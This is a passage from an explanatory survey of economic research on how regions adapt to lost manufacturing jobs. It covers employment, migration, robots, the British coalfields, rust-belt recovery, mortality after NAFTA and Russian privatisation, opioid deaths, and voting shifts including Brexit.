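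Some of the rebound may have come from earlier population trends rather than trade. The working-age population grew by about 5 percent more in highly exposed zones than in average ones, but by only 3 percent more after accounting for those trends. However, earlier trends cannot easily explain why the number of young adults in exposed zones fell for several years after 2001 and began to climb steeply only later in the decade.

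### Who took the new jobs

Most of the new jobs went to people who had not been working in 2000. The largest group had been under 18 that year, and the second largest was adults starting their first recorded American job, many of them immigrants. Exposed zones did not have unusually many children in 2000, so the increase in young workers was not just the result of a large generation reaching working age.

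Women took about three-quarters of the net gain in jobs, and college graduates took more than 90 percent. US-born Hispanic people and Asian immigrants gained the most. Nearly all the net losses fell on US-born white and Black people without a degree. Black workers lost almost as many jobs as white workers, although they started with far fewer.

The new jobs also paid less. In 2000, 84 percent of factory workers were in industries that paid an above-average premium, compared with 39 percent of other workers. By 2019, jobs in the bottom third of the earnings distribution made up 62 percent of the net gain in exposed zones, and jobs in the top third 6 percent.

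Few factory workers moved into the growing sectors. According to NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* (2025), these moves accounted for 14 percent of the fall in factory jobs and 6 percent of the growth in other jobs. More than half of the fall occurred because fewer young people went into factory work than in earlier generations. Factory employment shrank largely by attrition, much as bootmaking had in Victorian England.

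A town can lose its main source of income and still add jobs, and Autor and colleagues suggest that government spending on older people is part of the reason. For example, a man laid off from a furniture plant at 58 might work in a hardware store for lower pay until he retires. Social Security then pays his pension and Medicare pays his hospital bills, so the hospital can hire a 25-year-old nurse. The nurse's job replaces the one the town lost, but the furniture worker never finds one as good. Services also need more workers than factories do for each dollar of sales, so a town can have more jobs and less income. This explanation fits the growth in health care and in the number of older residents, but the researchers did not test it directly.

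### What became of the factory workers

The study also followed everyone who had worked in a factory in 2000, whether or not they lost their job. By 2010, those from highly exposed zones were about 1 percentage point less likely to be employed than those from average zones. This gap had mostly closed by 2019. Workers from highly exposed zones were then 2.5 points more likely to have a local job outside manufacturing, and less likely to have a local factory job or a job in another zone.

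The quality of their jobs did not recover. Workers who started in the bottom or middle third of earners were less likely to reach the top third, and those in the middle were more likely to fall to the bottom. Even middle earners who stayed in local factories were less likely to move up. The best-paid workers lost ground in the first decade but had nearly caught up by 2019. Autor and colleagues conclude that factory workers as a group did not fully recover their earnings.

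The one-point gap in employment is compatible with severe losses for the minority who were laid off, like the 25 percent pay losses in Pennsylvania. The gap is an average over all factory workers, including the many who kept their jobs, and it measures only the effect of being in a more exposed zone. The US recovery in employment may not be typical. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, concluded in 2026 that trade and technology shocks cause persistent joblessness among people who held factory jobs when the shocks hit.

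### Why so few people left

Economists had expected many of these workers to leave. In standard models, people compare pay and living costs in different places and move until nobody can gain by moving again. In 1992, Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Katz found that when an American state lost jobs, its unemployment rate returned to normal within about six years, mainly because workers moved out. Many trade models also assumed that workers could change industries easily. Under these assumptions, Chinese imports would slightly lower the pay of less-educated workers everywhere instead of doing great damage to a few towns.

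Workers in exposed zones became less likely to take a job elsewhere. Within two years of the shock, the number doing so had fallen by about half a percent of the working-age population, relative to average zones, and it was still lower in 2019. Migration did reduce the local workforce, but only because arrivals fell by more than departures. College graduates moved in and out more often, as the models predict. White workers and people without a degree mostly stayed.

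Age probably kept many factory workers from moving. More than half were at least 40 in 2000, and a 55-year-old has only about ten years to earn back the cost of a move. Nearly four in five had no four-year degree, and less-educated Americans had long been slower to leave declining areas. Family ties also matter, since people who move away leave behind relatives who might look after their children or lend them money.

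Housing can discourage both owners and renters from leaving a town that loses jobs. House prices there tend to fall, and an owner who sells may not be able to afford a home in a growing city. Falling prices also make staying more attractive to renters. Suppose a woman can earn $34,000 a year in her hometown or $40,000 in a city, and rent is $8,000 a year at home and $15,000 in the city. Moving would leave her with $1,000 a year less after rent. Government benefits also buy more where living costs are low.

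Workers may also have had nowhere better to go, because the same imports had hit the other places where their skills were useful. Autor and colleagues could not tell which of these reasons mattered most. Displaced southern sharecroppers had far more reason to leave, since they owned no house and could earn much more in the North.

The models also usually covered only how existing workers moved between places and industries. They left out teenagers and immigrants who had yet to choose a first job, even though these groups accounted for most of the adjustment.

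### Robots in the United States and Germany

Robots, unlike imports, can replace workers in a factory that stays open. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied how robots affected American commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. They measured each zone's exposure using its earlier mix of industries and the number of robots those industries had installed in five European countries, which were ahead of the United States in adopting robots. The China shock studies similarly relied on other countries' imports.

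Relative to less exposed zones, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of adults with a job by about 0.4 percentage points and wages by about 0.8 percent. But a region that automates also sells cheaper goods to the rest of the country, which helps people elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model to allow for this, and their national estimates were about half as large, equivalent to roughly three jobs lost per robot. As with the China shock, the national figure depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with regional data. Carmakers used far more robots than any other industry, so the results depend heavily on places like Detroit.

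German industry had many more robots per worker, but total employment did not fall. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found that robots reduced factory employment but that new service jobs in the same areas fully made up for the loss. An earlier presentation of the study, *Adjusting to Robots* (2018), estimated that each robot eliminated two factory jobs.

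When German factories installed robots, their existing workers became more likely to stay with their employer, often by taking on new tasks, and several measures suggested that their new jobs were better than the old ones. The job losses came mainly from factories hiring fewer young people. For example, a carmaker might retrain its welders to maintain welding robots and take on fewer apprentices. Dauth and colleagues also found that young people responded by choosing university over vocational training. The study does not show whether they ended up better or worse off over their careers.

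German law makes dismissals expensive, so employers have more reason to retrain their existing workers. Elected works councils also give German employees a say in how firms carry out layoffs. But legal protection probably isn't the whole explanation, because Dutch employees are also well protected and still became more likely to leave firms that automated. German carmakers and machine builders were exporting more in these years, which made it easier to find other work for their staff. Job security did not protect pay in general. The 2018 presentation reported that wages and workers' share of income fell while productivity rose.

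In contrast, Deng, Mueller and colleagues (2023) followed individual German plants that had installed robots and found that young workers there gained the most. Both results could be right, because a plant that installs robots may grow by taking customers from one that doesn't, and a comparison of regions includes hiring at both plants.

### The British coalfields

German factory workers could often change tasks without changing employers, but British coal miners could not, because their employers closed the pits. Britain had about 170 working coal mines when the miners' strike began in 1984 and fewer than 50 ten years later. Many mining villages had no other large employer, yet the official unemployment rate in the coalfields hardly changed between the 1981 and 1991 censuses.

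Christina Beatty and Stephen Fothergill, researchers at Sheffield Hallam University, explained this in 1996 with a set of labor market accounts. They reasoned that if an area loses jobs, its workers must go somewhere, and the totals have to balance:

fall in local jobs + natural growth of the workforce = net migration out + extra commuting out + extra places on government schemes + rise in people outside the labor force + rise in recorded unemployment

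Suppose a district loses 1,000 men's jobs while 100 more young men reach working age than old men retire. If 300 of these 1,100 men move away, 150 find work in a nearby city, 50 join training schemes and 550 stop looking for work, the unemployment count rises by only 50. Beatty and Fothergill found that the largest response in the real coalfields was also that men left the labor force. Some men moved away, but migration absorbed only part of the job loss.

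Many of the men who left the labor force went onto incapacity benefits, which the government paid to people it considered too ill or disabled to work. These benefits were usually higher than unemployment benefits, and claimants did not have to look for work. Unlike incapacity benefits, unemployment benefits also depended on household income after a year, so an unemployed man could lose his if his wife had a job. Across Britain, the number of working-age people on incapacity benefits rose from about 750,000 in the late 1970s to about 2.5 million by the mid-1990s.

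Many miners had damaged lungs, backs or knees, and Beatty and Fothergill did not accuse the claimants of fraud. But many miners had also worked for years despite poor health, and started claiming only after their pit closed and no other employer wanted them. Beatty and Fothergill therefore estimated how many claimants would have had jobs in a strong economy. They took the claim rates in prosperous parts of southern England as a benchmark, adjusted it for the poorer health of industrial areas, and counted claimants above that level as hidden unemployed.

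That estimate depends on the benchmark. If mining damaged men's health more than the adjustment allowed for, the method overstates hidden unemployment. The general finding is more secure, because ill health alone does not explain why so many men left the labor force soon after the pits closed. The official unemployment rate can therefore look normal in a place where much of the workforce has stopped looking for work.

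The coalfields gained new jobs, some with the help of regional aid. In 2007 Beatty, Fothergill and Ryan Powell estimated that other industries had replaced about 60 percent of the men's coal jobs lost in England and Wales since 1981. Even so, a 2014 report by Sheffield Hallam researchers counted about 50 jobs in the coalfields for every 100 working-age residents, compared with 67 across Britain. Some of that gap is harmless, since many residents commute to jobs in nearby cities.

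Long-term joblessness seems to have been more common among British miners than among American factory workers after the China shock, perhaps partly because the miners lost their jobs when national unemployment was very high. The American study also averages over all factory workers, while the British accounts focus on places where the main industry had almost disappeared.

### Which industrial cities recovered

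The coalfields and the zones hit by Chinese imports are extreme cases. *The World's Rust Belts* (Gagliardi, Moretti and Serafinelli, 2023) compares a broader range of places, covering 1,993 cities in France, West Germany, Britain, Italy, Japan and the United States. Each city includes the suburbs from which people commute.

A study of cities in six countries identified the decade when each country's factory employment peaked: 1970 in Britain and the United States, 1980 in France and Italy, and 1990 in Germany and Japan. It counted a city as a manufacturing hub if factories provided a larger share of its jobs that year than in two-thirds of the country's cities. From the peak to 2010, total employment in 34 percent of hubs grew at least as fast, on average per decade, as the country's average.

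The 34 percent are hubs that grew faster than the average city in their country, not necessarily hubs that regained the jobs they had lost. American cities grew by an average of 20 percent a decade, so a hub that grew by 15 percent a decade counts as a failure. West German cities grew by only 1 percent a decade, so a hub that grew by 2 percent counts as a success. NBER's *Global Evidence on the Decline and Recovery of Rust Belt Cities* (2024) describes the successful German hubs as having returned to their earlier employment levels, but it did not measure that. It also did not measure the share of adults with a job, or whether former factory workers held any of the new jobs.

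If a city's dependence on factories made no difference, perhaps a little under half of hubs would have matched the average. So 34 percent is a real shortfall, but it also means that Detroit and Liverpool are not typical of industrial cities. The share varied widely between countries:

| Country | Years covered | Hubs that grew at least as fast as the national average |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (West) | 1990–2010 | 47% |
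| Italy | 1980–2010 | 39% |
| Japan | 1990–2010 | 33% |
| France | 1980–2010 | 30% |
| Britain | 1970–2010 | 28% |
| United States | 1970–2010 | 17% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Britain and the United States, because their hubs had 40 years to fall behind and German hubs had only 20. But American hubs did much worse than British ones over the same period. Among the fifth of American cities that depended most on factories, only 6 percent kept up with the national average.

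Gagliardi and colleagues found that cities with more college graduates when manufacturing employment peaked did better afterwards. The Ohio cities of Columbus and Toledo had similar shares of factory jobs in 1970. Columbus, home to Ohio State University, then grew slightly faster than the average American city, while Toledo fell behind by 13 percent a decade. Across all the countries except Japan, which lacked early data on education, each extra percentage point of graduates went with job growth that was 1.2 percentage points faster per decade.

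Graduates might have moved to cities that already had good prospects, so the study used distance to an old college as an instrumental variable. Cities closer to a college that had existed at least 20 years before the peak had more graduates, and a college founded that early is unlikely to have been a response to later job growth. By this estimate, a graduate share one percentage point higher raised growth by about 3 percentage points a decade. One point was a large difference at the time, because only about 4 percent of people in the average city had a degree.

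The method assumes that an old college affected later job growth only by giving a city more graduates. But colleges are also large employers, and many expanded greatly after 1970. The researchers checked that cities near colleges had not been growing faster before the peak, and they got similar results using only colleges that were at least 50 years old. Neither check rules out benefits that began after the peak, such as growth in student numbers or research money. The result is therefore better evidence for the benefit of having a college nearby than for the benefit of graduates alone.

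Another American study suggests that having a college helps a region cope with the decline of manufacturing. Greg Howard, Russell Weinstein and Yuhao Yang compared counties where states had once placed teacher-training colleges with counties where they had placed insane asylums. Many of the colleges later became regional universities, and those counties coped better. Both groups had received a state institution, so the difference is less likely to reflect political influence or a good location.

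Cities with more graduates did not keep more of their factory jobs. In Britain and the United States, the only countries with detailed enough data, these cities gained more jobs in services that employ many graduates, such as finance, education and research, though the estimate is imprecise. American hubs had unusually few graduates compared with the rest of the country. Gagliardi and colleagues calculate that if graduates had been spread evenly, 30 percent of American hubs would have kept up with the national average, instead of 17 percent.

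Comparisons of regions that lost industry suggest that governments should invest in local colleges as well as in buildings and machinery. But the cities that recovered already had their graduates when the factories began to close. A college founded after the closures would take years to produce graduates, who might then leave, and laid-off workers in their 50s would probably retire before the city benefited much.

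## Comparisons of death rates across regions that lost industry

The loss of industry may shorten the lives of displaced workers and of other people in their town. Death certificates record where each person lived, so researchers can compare death rates across regions, as they do with jobs.

### Mexican imports after NAFTA

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect on January 1, 1994, and gradually removed tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico. The United States already traded almost freely with Canada, so the main change for American employers was more competition from Mexico. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi (2026), in *Trading Goods for Lives*, compared deaths in 722 commuting zones between 1986 and 2008. They measured exposure as:

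exposure of zone *i* = sum over industries *j* of (share of *i*'s jobs in *j*) × (Mexico's export strength in *j*) × (US tariff on *j*)

A zone was highly exposed if many of its people worked in industries that tariffs had protected and in which Mexico was a strong exporter. Many such zones were in the Southeast and already had high death rates, so Finkelstein and colleagues compared zones within the same broad region and adjusted for differences in their workforces, including the share in manufacturing. Before 1994, death rates in more and less exposed zones had followed similar trends. Afterwards, they gradually diverged as tariffs fell and factory jobs disappeared.

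After adjusting for differences in the age of each zone's population, yearly mortality from 1994 to 2008 rose by 1.9 percent more in the most exposed quarter of zones than in the least exposed quarter. The gap averaged 1.0 percent up to 2000 and 2.7 percent after that. Average exposure was 0.35 of the distance between the two groups, so mortality in a zone with average exposure rose by about 0.35 × 1.9, or 0.7 percent. That is about 7 extra deaths a year in a city where 1,000 people would normally die.

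Mortality rose among men and women of all ages, but it rose most among men who were 25 to 44 in 1994. Their death rate rose by 8.9 percent more in the most exposed quarter of zones than in the least exposed, compared with 0.9 percent for men 65 and over. The younger men had also lost the most jobs. But few men of that age die in a normal year, so about half of the extra deaths were still among people 65 and over.

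Three-quarters of those older people were women, most of them widows. Finkelstein and colleagues suspect their families had less money to give them. In a separate survey, widows received twice as much from their children and grandchildren as married women of the same age did. That makes the explanation plausible, but nobody has traced the deaths to the lost payments.

Deaths from almost every major cause increased, especially from infectious disease. Suicides and drug deaths rose too, but deaths of despair were a small share of all deaths. People in exposed zones also smoked more and reported worse health. The researchers found no net fall in these zones' population and no change in its mix of ages and sexes, so migration is unlikely to explain the results.

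The economists Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro had estimated in 2015 that NAFTA permanently raised American real wages by 0.11 percent. To compare that gain with the deaths, Finkelstein and her co-authors put a value on a year of life. With their assumption about how much people dislike risk, the calculation is:

net effect = wage gain + percentage change in life expectancy × (value of a year of life + 1)

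This calculation values a year of life as a multiple of a person's yearly consumption. A 45-year-old man lost about 11 days of remaining life on average, or roughly 0.093 percent. If a year of life is worth twice his yearly consumption, the net effect is 0.11 − 0.093 × 3, a loss of 0.17 percent of consumption. If it is worth five times his yearly consumption, the loss is 0.45 percent.

The calculation shows a net loss even at low values of life, and would show a gain only if a year of life were worth less than a fifth of a year's consumption. The missing intercept is a bigger problem, because a comparison between zones would not detect a health improvement that cheaper goods brought everywhere. At the lower value of life, such an improvement would have to cancel about 60 percent of the estimated deaths before NAFTA produced a net gain. Finkelstein and colleagues doubt that it did, since studies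 that isolate the effect of extra income on mortality mostly find little or no benefit. They also warn that the wage estimate may omit other gains and losses, and they present the calculation as an illustration, not a final verdict on NAFTA.

### Factory jobs and other jobs

These results seem to conflict with the well-known finding that death rates fall when unemployment rises in recessions. The economist Christopher Ruhm reported this pattern in the United States in 2000, and later studies found it in Canada and several European countries. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and two colleagues found in 2025 that death rates also fell in the places where the Great Recession destroyed the most jobs.

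The 2026 study offers a way to reconcile the two. It compares four sources of local job loss by the share of lost jobs that were in manufacturing, and by the change in mortality for each percentage-point fall they caused in the share of adults in work.

| Source of job loss | Share of lost jobs in manufacturing | Change in mortality per point of employment lost |
|---|---|---|
| NAFTA | 82% | +1.44% |
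| China shock | 91% | +1.54% |
| Great Recession | 15% | −0.75% |
| Ordinary yearly changes, 1986–2008 | 33% | −0.35% |

Trade and recessions differ in many ways besides the share of factory jobs, so the table alone is weak evidence. Finkelstein and her co-authors therefore compared zones during the Great Recession, when some lost mainly factory jobs and others lost mainly jobs in construction, retail and services. Each percentage point of employment lost in manufacturing raised a zone's mortality by 1.4 percent, while each point lost in other sectors lowered it by 1.1 percent.

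If a zone loses 5 points of employment and 15 percent of the lost jobs are in factories, these estimates imply that mortality falls by about 3.6 percent (0.75 × 1.4 − 4.25 × 1.1). If 90 percent of the lost jobs are in factories, it rises by about 5.8 percent. By these estimates, mortality rises whenever factories account for more than about 44 percent of the lost jobs.

The researchers then used a similar calculation, based only on the recession, to predict the effects of trade. They predicted a rise of 1.1 percent per point for NAFTA and 1.4 percent for the China shock, close to the measured rises of 1.4 and 1.5 percent. This agreement is good evidence for the split, although the NAFTA prediction is so imprecise that the true figure could be zero.

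It is less clear why the two kinds of job loss have opposite effects. In recessions, death rates fall by similar percentages at all ages, so most of the people who avoid dying are elderly and had no job to lose. Cleaner air is one reason, according to the 2025 study. Factory closures might also cut pollution, but if they do, something else must outweigh the benefit.

Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that losing factory jobs raised mortality because those jobs paid better, lasted longer and were more often unionized than other jobs. Another possible explanation is that factories employ many prime-age men, whose health suffers most when they lose work. But in the Great Recession, mortality also rose where women and older men lost factory jobs, and it fell where prime-age men lost other jobs.

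It may also matter whether the lost jobs come back. The effect of losing factory jobs grew from 0.4 percent per point in 2007–09 to 1.8 percent in 2010–16, which is consistent with harm that builds up when jobs don't return. If the harm comes from losing good pay and long tenure, losing secure office jobs could be just as harmful, but none of these comparisons tests that.

### Chinese imports, car plants and robots

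Studies of more specific shocks have mostly looked at particular causes of death. *Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (Pierce and Schott, 2016) studied the effects of Congress's decision in 2000 to give China permanent normal trade relations. Tariffs on Chinese goods were already low, but until then they would have risen sharply if Congress had refused to renew the low rates in any year. The possible increase varied by industry, so counties lost different amounts of protection depending on what they made.

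More exposed counties later had higher rates of suicide and related causes of death, mainly among white people and especially white men. The estimate in the table above, 1.54 percent per point of lost employment, covers all ages and all causes of death, so it gives a sense of the China shock's total effect.

The closure of a car plant is easier to date than a gradual rise in imports. In *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality*, Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues (2019) studied 112 counties within commuting distance of an assembly plant and among the fifth of American counties most dependent on manufacturing. Plants closed near 29 counties between 2002 and 2009 and stayed open near the other 83. Both groups started with about one opioid death a year per 100,000 working-age adults.

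Five years after a plant closed, the county's opioid death rate had risen by 8.6 per 100,000 more than in counties that kept their plants (95 percent confidence interval, 2.6 to 14.6). The rate in the counties that kept their plants was about 12 per 100,000. The corresponding increases were 20.1 per 100,000 among white men aged 18 to 34 and 12.8 among older white men. Many of the younger men would have been too young to have worked at the plant for long, if at all, so the loss of future jobs may have mattered as much as layoffs.

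Venkataramani and colleagues found a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect in nearby counties that depended less on manufacturing. They also found no sign that closures changed migration. The comparison controls for nationwide changes in drug supply, but not for changes that reached one region before another. This is a weakness because the closures took place in only ten commuting zones, so a new heroin route into a few of them could have distorted the result.

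*Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) used Acemoglu and Restrepo's approach to study how robots affected mortality between 1993 and 2007. According to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, each additional robot per 1,000 workers led to 8 more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and 4 more per 100,000 women of that age. Deaths from overdose, suicide, homicide and heart disease increased, though not in every group.

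The effect of robots on suicides and overdoses among middle-aged men was weaker in states with more generous unemployment insurance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. These states differ from others in many ways, so this is only suggestive evidence that the programs saved lives. Still, the difference makes it unlikely that the same number of robots leads to the same number of deaths everywhere.

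### Single-industry towns in Russia

A much larger rise in deaths followed the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991. Russian men's life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994. In those years the government also began privatizing state enterprises. Soviet enterprises had kept more workers than they needed, and in many towns the main employer also provided housing, health care and day care. Like enclosure, privatization threatened people's livelihoods by changing property rights.

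*The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) compared 20 towns in European Russia that each depended on one enterprise. In ten "fast" towns, the state had sold or given away at least 90 percent of the enterprise's shares within two years. In ten "slow" towns, it had transferred less than half in any two-year period. The researchers paired fast towns with slow towns that had been similar around 1991 in characteristics such as population, mortality, wages, pollution and alcohol poisoning.

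Official records did not link deaths to people's work and habits, so interviewers visited households in 2014 and 2015 and asked about parents, siblings and male partners. They collected usable information on 12,086 men of working age. Between 1992 and 1998, 10.6 percent of the men in the fast towns died, compared with 9.3 percent in the slow ones. The death rate was 17 percent higher in the fast towns after adjusting for age, education and occupation, and 13 percent higher (confidence interval 1 to 26 percent) after also adjusting for drinking, smoking, poverty and marital status. The estimates for women were similar but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

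Two other comparisons support the result. The two groups of towns had similar death rates from 1985 to 1991, before privatization. Death rates were also similar among relatives who had lived elsewhere for much of the 1990s, whether their families came from fast or slow towns. But the study relies on memories more than 20 years old, and the fast and slow towns may have differed in ways that the matching did not account for.

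Azarova and colleagues list unemployment as a likely cause, but their data give it little support. Relatives reported that about 13 percent of men in each kind of town were out of work in the 1990s. They may have forgotten short spells without work, and some men kept a job on paper while their employer stopped paying them. Still, the loss of company housing and health care, or fear about the future, may explain more of the gap than lost jobs.

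The study added to an older argument about what caused Russia's mortality crisis. David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee reported in 2009 that men's death rates rose by about 13 percent in post-communist countries that privatized en masse. Christopher Gerry and two colleagues disputed this in 2010, and critics pointed out that these countries differed from the rest in other ways and that one cannot tell from national averages which individuals died. The political scientist Daniel Treisman blamed a sharp fall in the relative price of vodka between 1990 and 1994. Some economists have argued that many of the dead were heavy drinkers who would have died in the late 1980s without Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol.

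Alcohol probably explains much more of the national crisis than the speed of privatization. A lasting 10 to 15 percent rise in mortality shortened the lives of displaced men in Pennsylvania by 1.0 to 1.5 years, so a 13 percent gap in mortality between fast and slow privatizing towns could account for only a small part of a six-year fall in life expectancy. Output, wages and public services also collapsed in the towns that privatized slowly, and the comparison doesn't measure any harm that both groups shared.

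Vodka prices are a less convincing explanation for the gap between the towns, because they fell across the country and Treisman measured them only in regional capitals. To explain the whole gap, alcohol would have had to become cheaper or easier to get mainly in the towns that privatized quickly, and no one has the local prices to check. Men may also have drunk more because privatization had upset their lives. If so, the 13 percent estimate is too low, because adjusting for drinking removes some of the harm privatization did.

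### Lost jobs and the supply of drugs

Researchers disagree in a similar way about why overdoses rose in the United States. The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who coined the term "deaths of despair", reported in 2015 that mortality among white Americans aged 45 to 54 had risen since 1999, mainly because of drugs, suicide and alcohol. They blame a long decline in working-class life, in which each generation of people without a college degree found worse jobs, married less and had weaker ties to their communities. They also say drug companies made the problem worse, so the dispute is about how much each cause contributed.

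Ruhm argues that the supply of drugs mattered far more than economic conditions. Comparing American counties in work published in 2018 and 2019, he found that worsening economic conditions explained less than a tenth of the rise in drug deaths between 1999 and 2015. Case and Deaton's supporters can reply that his measures, such as unemployment and house prices, capture a few bad years better than a decline over decades. His result is therefore stronger evidence against recessions as the cause than against the slow loss of good jobs.

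The timing of the deaths supports Ruhm's account. Cerdá, Krawczyk and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions*, describe how, from the mid-1990s, drug companies promoted opioids as safe for long-term pain. The average amount prescribed per person rose from 96 milligrams in 1997 to more than 700 in 2007. Heroin deaths began climbing in about 2010, and after 2013 dealers began mixing heroin with fentanyl, which is 30 to 40 times as strong. By 2018 synthetic opioids such as fentanyl were involved in more than 31,000 deaths a year, even though American factories had been adding jobs since 2010.

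Differences between states also suggest that supply mattered. In the 1990s, a few states, including New York and Illinois, required doctors to use special forms for opioids and send a copy to the authorities. The economist Abby Alpert and three colleagues found in 2022 that the maker of OxyContin, a powerful prescription opioid, marketed it less in those states. Overdose deaths then grew more slowly there, even though New York and Illinois had lost many factory jobs.

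Racial differences also help tell the explanations apart. Black workers lost a larger share of their jobs to Chinese imports than white workers did, so job loss alone should have raised Black overdose deaths sharply in the 2000s. There is little evidence that it did. Doctors were less likely to prescribe opioids to Black patients than to white patients with the same level of pain, which may have protected Black patients. Cerdá and colleagues report that overdose deaths rose fastest in relative terms among Black Americans and Native Americans in the 2010s, when illegal heroin and fentanyl overtook prescription opioids.

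But drug supply cannot easily explain why NAFTA raised deaths from so many other causes, or why mortality in exposed zones was already rising in the 1990s, before opioid deaths became common. The NAFTA results also held up when Finkelstein and colleagues adjusted for the opioid epidemic. Suicide depends less on the drug market, so it provides another check. *Ecological factors associated with suicide mortality among non-Hispanic whites* compares 704 commuting zones and finds that suicide was less common where more people worked in manufacturing, with a stronger association among women than men. This is only a correlation, but it fits Case and Deaton's account better than Ruhm's.

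The delay between lost jobs and drug deaths can be long. Middlesbrough, in northeast England, lost much of its heavy industry in the late 20th century, but drug deaths among men in England rose substantially only after 2012. *They're not mentally ill, their lives are just shit* (Price, McGowan and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 13 people who worked with vulnerable residents, in jobs such as policing, drug treatment and housing. The interviewees blamed the loss of industry for the town's poverty, but also said that drug deaths had climbed after the government cut funding for treatment from 2010. The study recorded their opinions and did not measure either effect.

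Both sides can be right, because lost factory jobs raised death rates in the places that lost them, while the supply of drugs probably explains most of the national rise in overdoses. The 112 counties in the car-plant study together accounted for only 3.4 percent of the country's opioid deaths, so even a large effect there would barely change the national total.

The two causes may also multiply each other's effects. Five years after a plant closed, a county's opioid death rate was roughly 70 percent higher than in counties that kept their plants. If closures always raised the rate by that proportion, a closure would have added less than one death per 100,000 people in 2001, when opioid overdoses killed about 1 person in 100,000 a year. It would have added more than eight once the rate in unaffected counties had reached 12.

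## Election results and voter surveys after job loss

English laborers who lost their winter work to threshing machines could not vote, and some of them rioted. Most workers displaced in recent decades can vote, so researchers have looked for political effects in election results and surveys.

"Radicalization" can refer to several political effects of job loss. In Europe it usually means growing support for radical parties, especially on the right. The United States has only two large parties, so researchers there look for polarization, in which politicians far from the center gain at the expense of moderates. Other studies measure hostility to trade or votes against the governing party. A laid-off worker who votes against the governing party has not necessarily become more extreme, since the opposition may be just as moderate.

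### American voters and import competition

*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) examines how the China shock affected American politics. The study places politicians on a left–right scale based on who else their donors supported, so a candidate who shares most donors with conservatives counts as conservative. The table compares a place more exposed to Chinese imports than three-quarters of the country with one more exposed than only a quarter.

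| Outcome | Years | Difference in the more exposed place | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News's share of the cable news audience | 2004–12 | +5.1 points | 0 to 10 |
| Donations from liberal donors | 2002–10 | +35% | 5 to 65 |
| Donations from moderate donors | 2002–10 | +12% | −7 to 30 |
| Donations from conservative donors | 2002–10 | +23% | −4 to 49 |
| Republican share of House votes | 2002–10 | −0.5 points | −6 to 5 |
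| Chance of electing a Republican to the House | 2002–10 | +11.8 points | 0 to 23 |
| Chance of electing a conservative Republican | 2002–16 | +13.2 points | −2 to 28 |
| Republican share of presidential votes | 2000–16 | +1.0 point | 0 to 2 |

Republicans could win more seats without winning more votes if they gained votes in close districts and lost them in safe ones. Suppose their share rises from 49 to 52 percent in a close district and falls from 70 to 66 percent in a safe one. Their average share drops by half a point, but they gain a seat. The separate estimates for close and safe districts fit this explanation, though they are imprecise.

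Exposure to imports helped conservative Republicans in counties with a white majority. In the other counties, it made a liberal Democrat 21.5 percentage points more likely to win by 2016, almost entirely at the expense of moderate Democrats. Both groups of counties had the same average exposure, so a larger shock in one group cannot explain the difference. Republicans gained seats overall because about 86 percent of districts had a white majority.

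Many of the confidence intervals include zero or come close to it, and Autor and his co-authors call their evidence "strong though not definitive". But the gains for liberal Democrats make it unlikely that the results only reflect a national shift to the right.

Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues (2021), in *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals*, found a larger shift in votes after NAFTA. They compared the quarter of counties most exposed to Mexican competition with the least exposed quarter. By 2000, employment in the most exposed counties had fallen by 5 to 8 percent relative to the least exposed. Their Republican share of the House vote, 38 percent before NAFTA, had risen by about 4.4 points relative to the least exposed. The most exposed counties, many of them in the South, had been the most Democratic quarter in House elections, but by 2000 they voted at least as Republican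 as any other quarter.

The shift began between 1992 and 1994, but NAFTA took effect only in January 1994, so voters who had switched by that November were mostly not reacting to jobs they had already lost. President Bill Clinton had pushed the agreement through Congress against the wishes of the unions that helped elect him. In the American Economic Association's *The political consequences of NAFTA* (2024), Gavin Wright, one of the researchers, distinguishes immediate anger at Clinton from a slower change as jobs disappeared.

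White southerners were already moving toward the Republicans, who won the House in 1994. Choi and her co-authors allowed for this by comparing counties within the same state, and the result held. The result weakened most when they adjusted for how many college graduates each county had in 1990, so some of the apparent effect of NAFTA may come from less-educated voters leaving the Democrats everywhere.

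Losing jobs to trade does not always help the right. Pierce, Schott and three colleagues reported in 2016 that counties more exposed to Chinese imports had moved toward the Democrats. Studies disagree partly because they cover different years and elections. Choi and colleagues suggest that publicity also mattered. Network news gave much more time to trade and jobs during the NAFTA debate than when Congress eased trade with China, so voters had a clearer idea of whom to blame for NAFTA.

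Hostility to trade is a more consistent response. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall found in 2015 that members of Congress from districts hit harder by Chinese imports became more likely to back protectionist bills, regardless of party. Their votes on other issues did not change in any regular way.

### Brexit and the radical right in Europe

In June 2016, 51.9 percent of British voters chose to leave the European Union (EU). In *Globalisation and Brexit*, Colantone and Stanig compared 167 regions by how much Chinese imports had grown between 1990 and 2007 in the industries each region had specialized in. As in the American studies, they used Chinese sales to another country, here the United States, as their instrumental variable.

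In the Brexit referendum, Leave's vote share was about 2 percentage points higher in regions one standard deviation more exposed to imports. The difference in exposure between the Gwent Valleys, an old industrial area in Wales, and Cardiff implies a gap of 4.5 points. The actual gap was 16 points, so most of it had other causes. Comparing regions cannot show whether imports decided the referendum, even though Leave would have lost if 2 percent of voters had switched. The comparison measures only differences between regions and misses any effect common to all of them (the missing intercept).

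Colantone and Stanig (2017), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, studied 76 elections in 15 western European countries between 1988 and 2007. They compared districts within the same country and election, which removes the effect of national events such as a scandal or a recession. Radical-right parties did better where Chinese imports had grown more in the two years before the vote. Voters there also moved more generally toward parties with nationalist and right-wing manifestos.

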